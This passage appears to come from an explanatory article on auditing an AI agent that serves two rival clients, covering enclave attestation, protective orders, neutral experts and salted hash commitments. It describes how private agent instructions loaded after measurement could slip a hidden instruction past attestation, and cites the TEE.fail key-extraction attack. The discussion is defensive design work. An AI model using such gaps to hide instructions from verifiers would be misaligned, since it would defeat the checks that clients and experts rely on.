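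The firm could use an enclave to run the program that assembles the agent's context. A's expert would read the source code, confirm that it opens only the listed files, and use the enclave's attestation to check that the firm had run exactly that program.

In the system by Jin and colleagues, however, the developer loads the private agent after the hardware has measured the filter. If the firm did the same, its private instructions could contain "cut the current at 43°C" without changing the program's hash. To detect this, the firm would have to include the instructions in what the hardware signs. The agent in Jin and colleagues' system also called a model outside the enclave, and the attestation doesn't cover what happens on the provider's servers.

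The expert must still read the code. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that an attestation shows which program ran but not whether it is harmless. Everyone also has to trust the hardware. SecurityWeek reports an attack called TEE.fail, in which researchers placed a device between a computer's processor and its memory and extracted secret keys, including those used for attestations. The attack requires physical access, which the firm has if it owns the machine. A should therefore prefer an enclave in a data centre that the firm's staff can't enter.

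### Checking a record that contains secrets

The record includes B's requirements and design, which B won't want A to read. The expert also needs A's notes, which B mustn't see, to judge whether an input came from them. In a US lawsuit, the judge can issue a protective order that limits who may read the documents and what they may use them for. The order might let A's outside lawyers see B's design, but not A's engineers. The judge can also appoint a neutral expert, much as Waymo and Uber agreed on one to check Uber's software. The neutral expert would have seen both clients' secrets, so they shouldn't design chargers for anyone else soon afterwards.

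The log itself can also leak secrets. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026) warns that logs full of sensitive values turn into a "shadow database", and proposes storing cryptographic commitments in place of the values. An ordinary hash isn't enough for A's threshold, because anyone could hash the 11 whole numbers from 40 to 50 and see which one matched. The firm should add a long random string r before hashing:

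commitment = H(r, 43)

It can keep r secret and reveal it only to the expert, who can then confirm the number.

If A and B can't agree on an expert, a model in an enclave might do some of the checking. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a model that inspects a company's private code in an enclave and releases only its assessment, which the hardware ties to the hash of the code. A similar model could compare the agent's inputs with A's notes without showing either to the other client, though it might miss a paraphrase. A and B should agree on the question in advance and allow only one answer. Otherwise B could find A's number by asking repeatedly, as it could with FlowSeal's checker.
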